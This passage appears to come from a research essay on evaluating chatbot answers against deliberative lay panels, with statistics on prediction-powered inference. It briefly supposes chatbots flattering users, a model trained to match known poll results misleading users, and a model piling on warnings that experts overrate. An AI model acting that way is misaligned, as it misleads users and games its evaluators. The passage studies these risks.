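The p-values allow a rough estimate of the size of the association. In an ordinary correlation test on the 29 political and 36 chatbot proposals, they would correspond to correlations of a little over 0.4. This estimate is uncertain because proposals on the same topic aren't independent. If it is about right, the shifts in one process account for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Random error in both sets of measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Even so, an overseer couldn't safely assume that a ten-minute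 conversation would produce the same result as a weekend's deliberation on any particular proposal.

Deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left it about the same. The standard deviation of opinion rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

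Using deliberation as the standard still relies on experts, because they choose the information in the briefings. The results also become outdated. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant information had changed since the poll. All the participants were in the United States, and people elsewhere might respond differently. And an AI that departed from a poll's result might have given its users a good argument that the poll's participants never heard.

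For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. A developer who did so could produce a model that flatters or misleads users to push them toward the 65 known results. Deliberation is a better standard if participants consider questions the developer hasn't seen, and if people investigate large differences before blaming the model.

### Correcting expert ratings with a few panels

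Deliberation is too expensive for every answer, but it can be used on a sample to correct a much larger set of expert ratings. The method has three steps:

1. Have experts rate a large number of items, such as chatbot answers.
2. Choose n of the items at random and have panels of laypeople rate them after deliberation.
3. Find the average difference between the panels' and experts' ratings on those n items, and add it to the experts' average for all items.

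In symbols, where L1 is a panel's considered rating and E is the experts' rating:

corrected average = average E on all items + average (L1 − E) on the n items

Suppose physicians rate 10,000 answers and give them an average of 7.0 out of 10. On a random 100 of these, the physicians average 6.9 and the panels average 6.3. The panels' average is 0.6 lower, so the corrected average for all 10,000 answers is 7.0 − 0.6 = 6.4. This is 0.1 higher than the panels' average because the physicians rated the sampled answers slightly lower than the full set.

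This removes any constant bias, however large. What matters is whether experts and panels tend to give high ratings to the same items. Let ρ be the correlation between their ratings, and suppose that both sets of ratings have the same variance, σ². If only the panels are used, the variance of the estimated average is σ²/n. With the correction, the experts' average for all items adds almost no uncertainty because there are so many ratings. The remaining uncertainty comes from the average difference on the n items, which has a variance of

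(σ² + σ² − 2ρσ²) / n = 2(1 − ρ)σ² / n

This is smaller than σ²/n only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, which means ρ must exceed 1/2. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance falls to 40% of the panel-only figure. If it is 0.3, the variance rises to 140%, and the developer would get a more precise estimate from the panel alone.

The developer can avoid this harm by giving the expert ratings a weight, λ:

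corrected average = λ × average E on all items + average (L1 − λE) on the n items

The variance is now (1 + λ² − 2λρ)σ²/n. Its minimum is (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, reached when λ equals ρ. The table shows each method's variance as a percentage of the panel-only variance.

| Correlation between experts and panels | Full correction (λ = 1) | Best weight (λ = ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
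| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |

With a correlation of 0.8 and the best weight on the expert ratings, the developer would need 36 items to match the precision of 100 items rated by panels alone. With a correlation of 0.3, the developer would still need 91.

This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name. Their method combines many easily obtained predictions from a machine learning system with a smaller number of trustworthy measurements. A later version, PPI++, uses the data to set the weight. In practice, the developer has to estimate ρ from the same few items, and an estimate based on 10 or 20 of them could be far off.

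The easier-to-collect ratings can come from experts or from an initial survey of laypeople. The developer should use whichever source correlates better with the panels, or combine the two. Experts' forecasts of the panels' ratings may also work better than the experts' own verdicts, as judges' forecasts of juries did. Even short AI conversations might help estimate how far deliberation shifts opinion on average across many proposals. If the shifts they produce have a correlation of about 0.4 with deliberative shifts, the best weight would reduce the variance of that estimate to 84% of what it would be without them.

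The method corrects only the average rating. Subtracting 0.6 from every physician's score would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged, so a model trained to produce the highest-rated answer would learn the same behavior. To correct the training, the developer would need to learn which features the physicians overrate, such as warnings, and adjust for each one. That requires more panel ratings, on items chosen to vary in those features.

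The correction also becomes outdated once training changes the model's answers. In the example with warnings, a developer who measured the bias on answers with three warnings would subtract 0.6 points. An answer with 33 warnings would then get a corrected score of 6.0, but informed patients would give it 0. The developer therefore has to send the panels a new random sample of answers after each substantial round of training.
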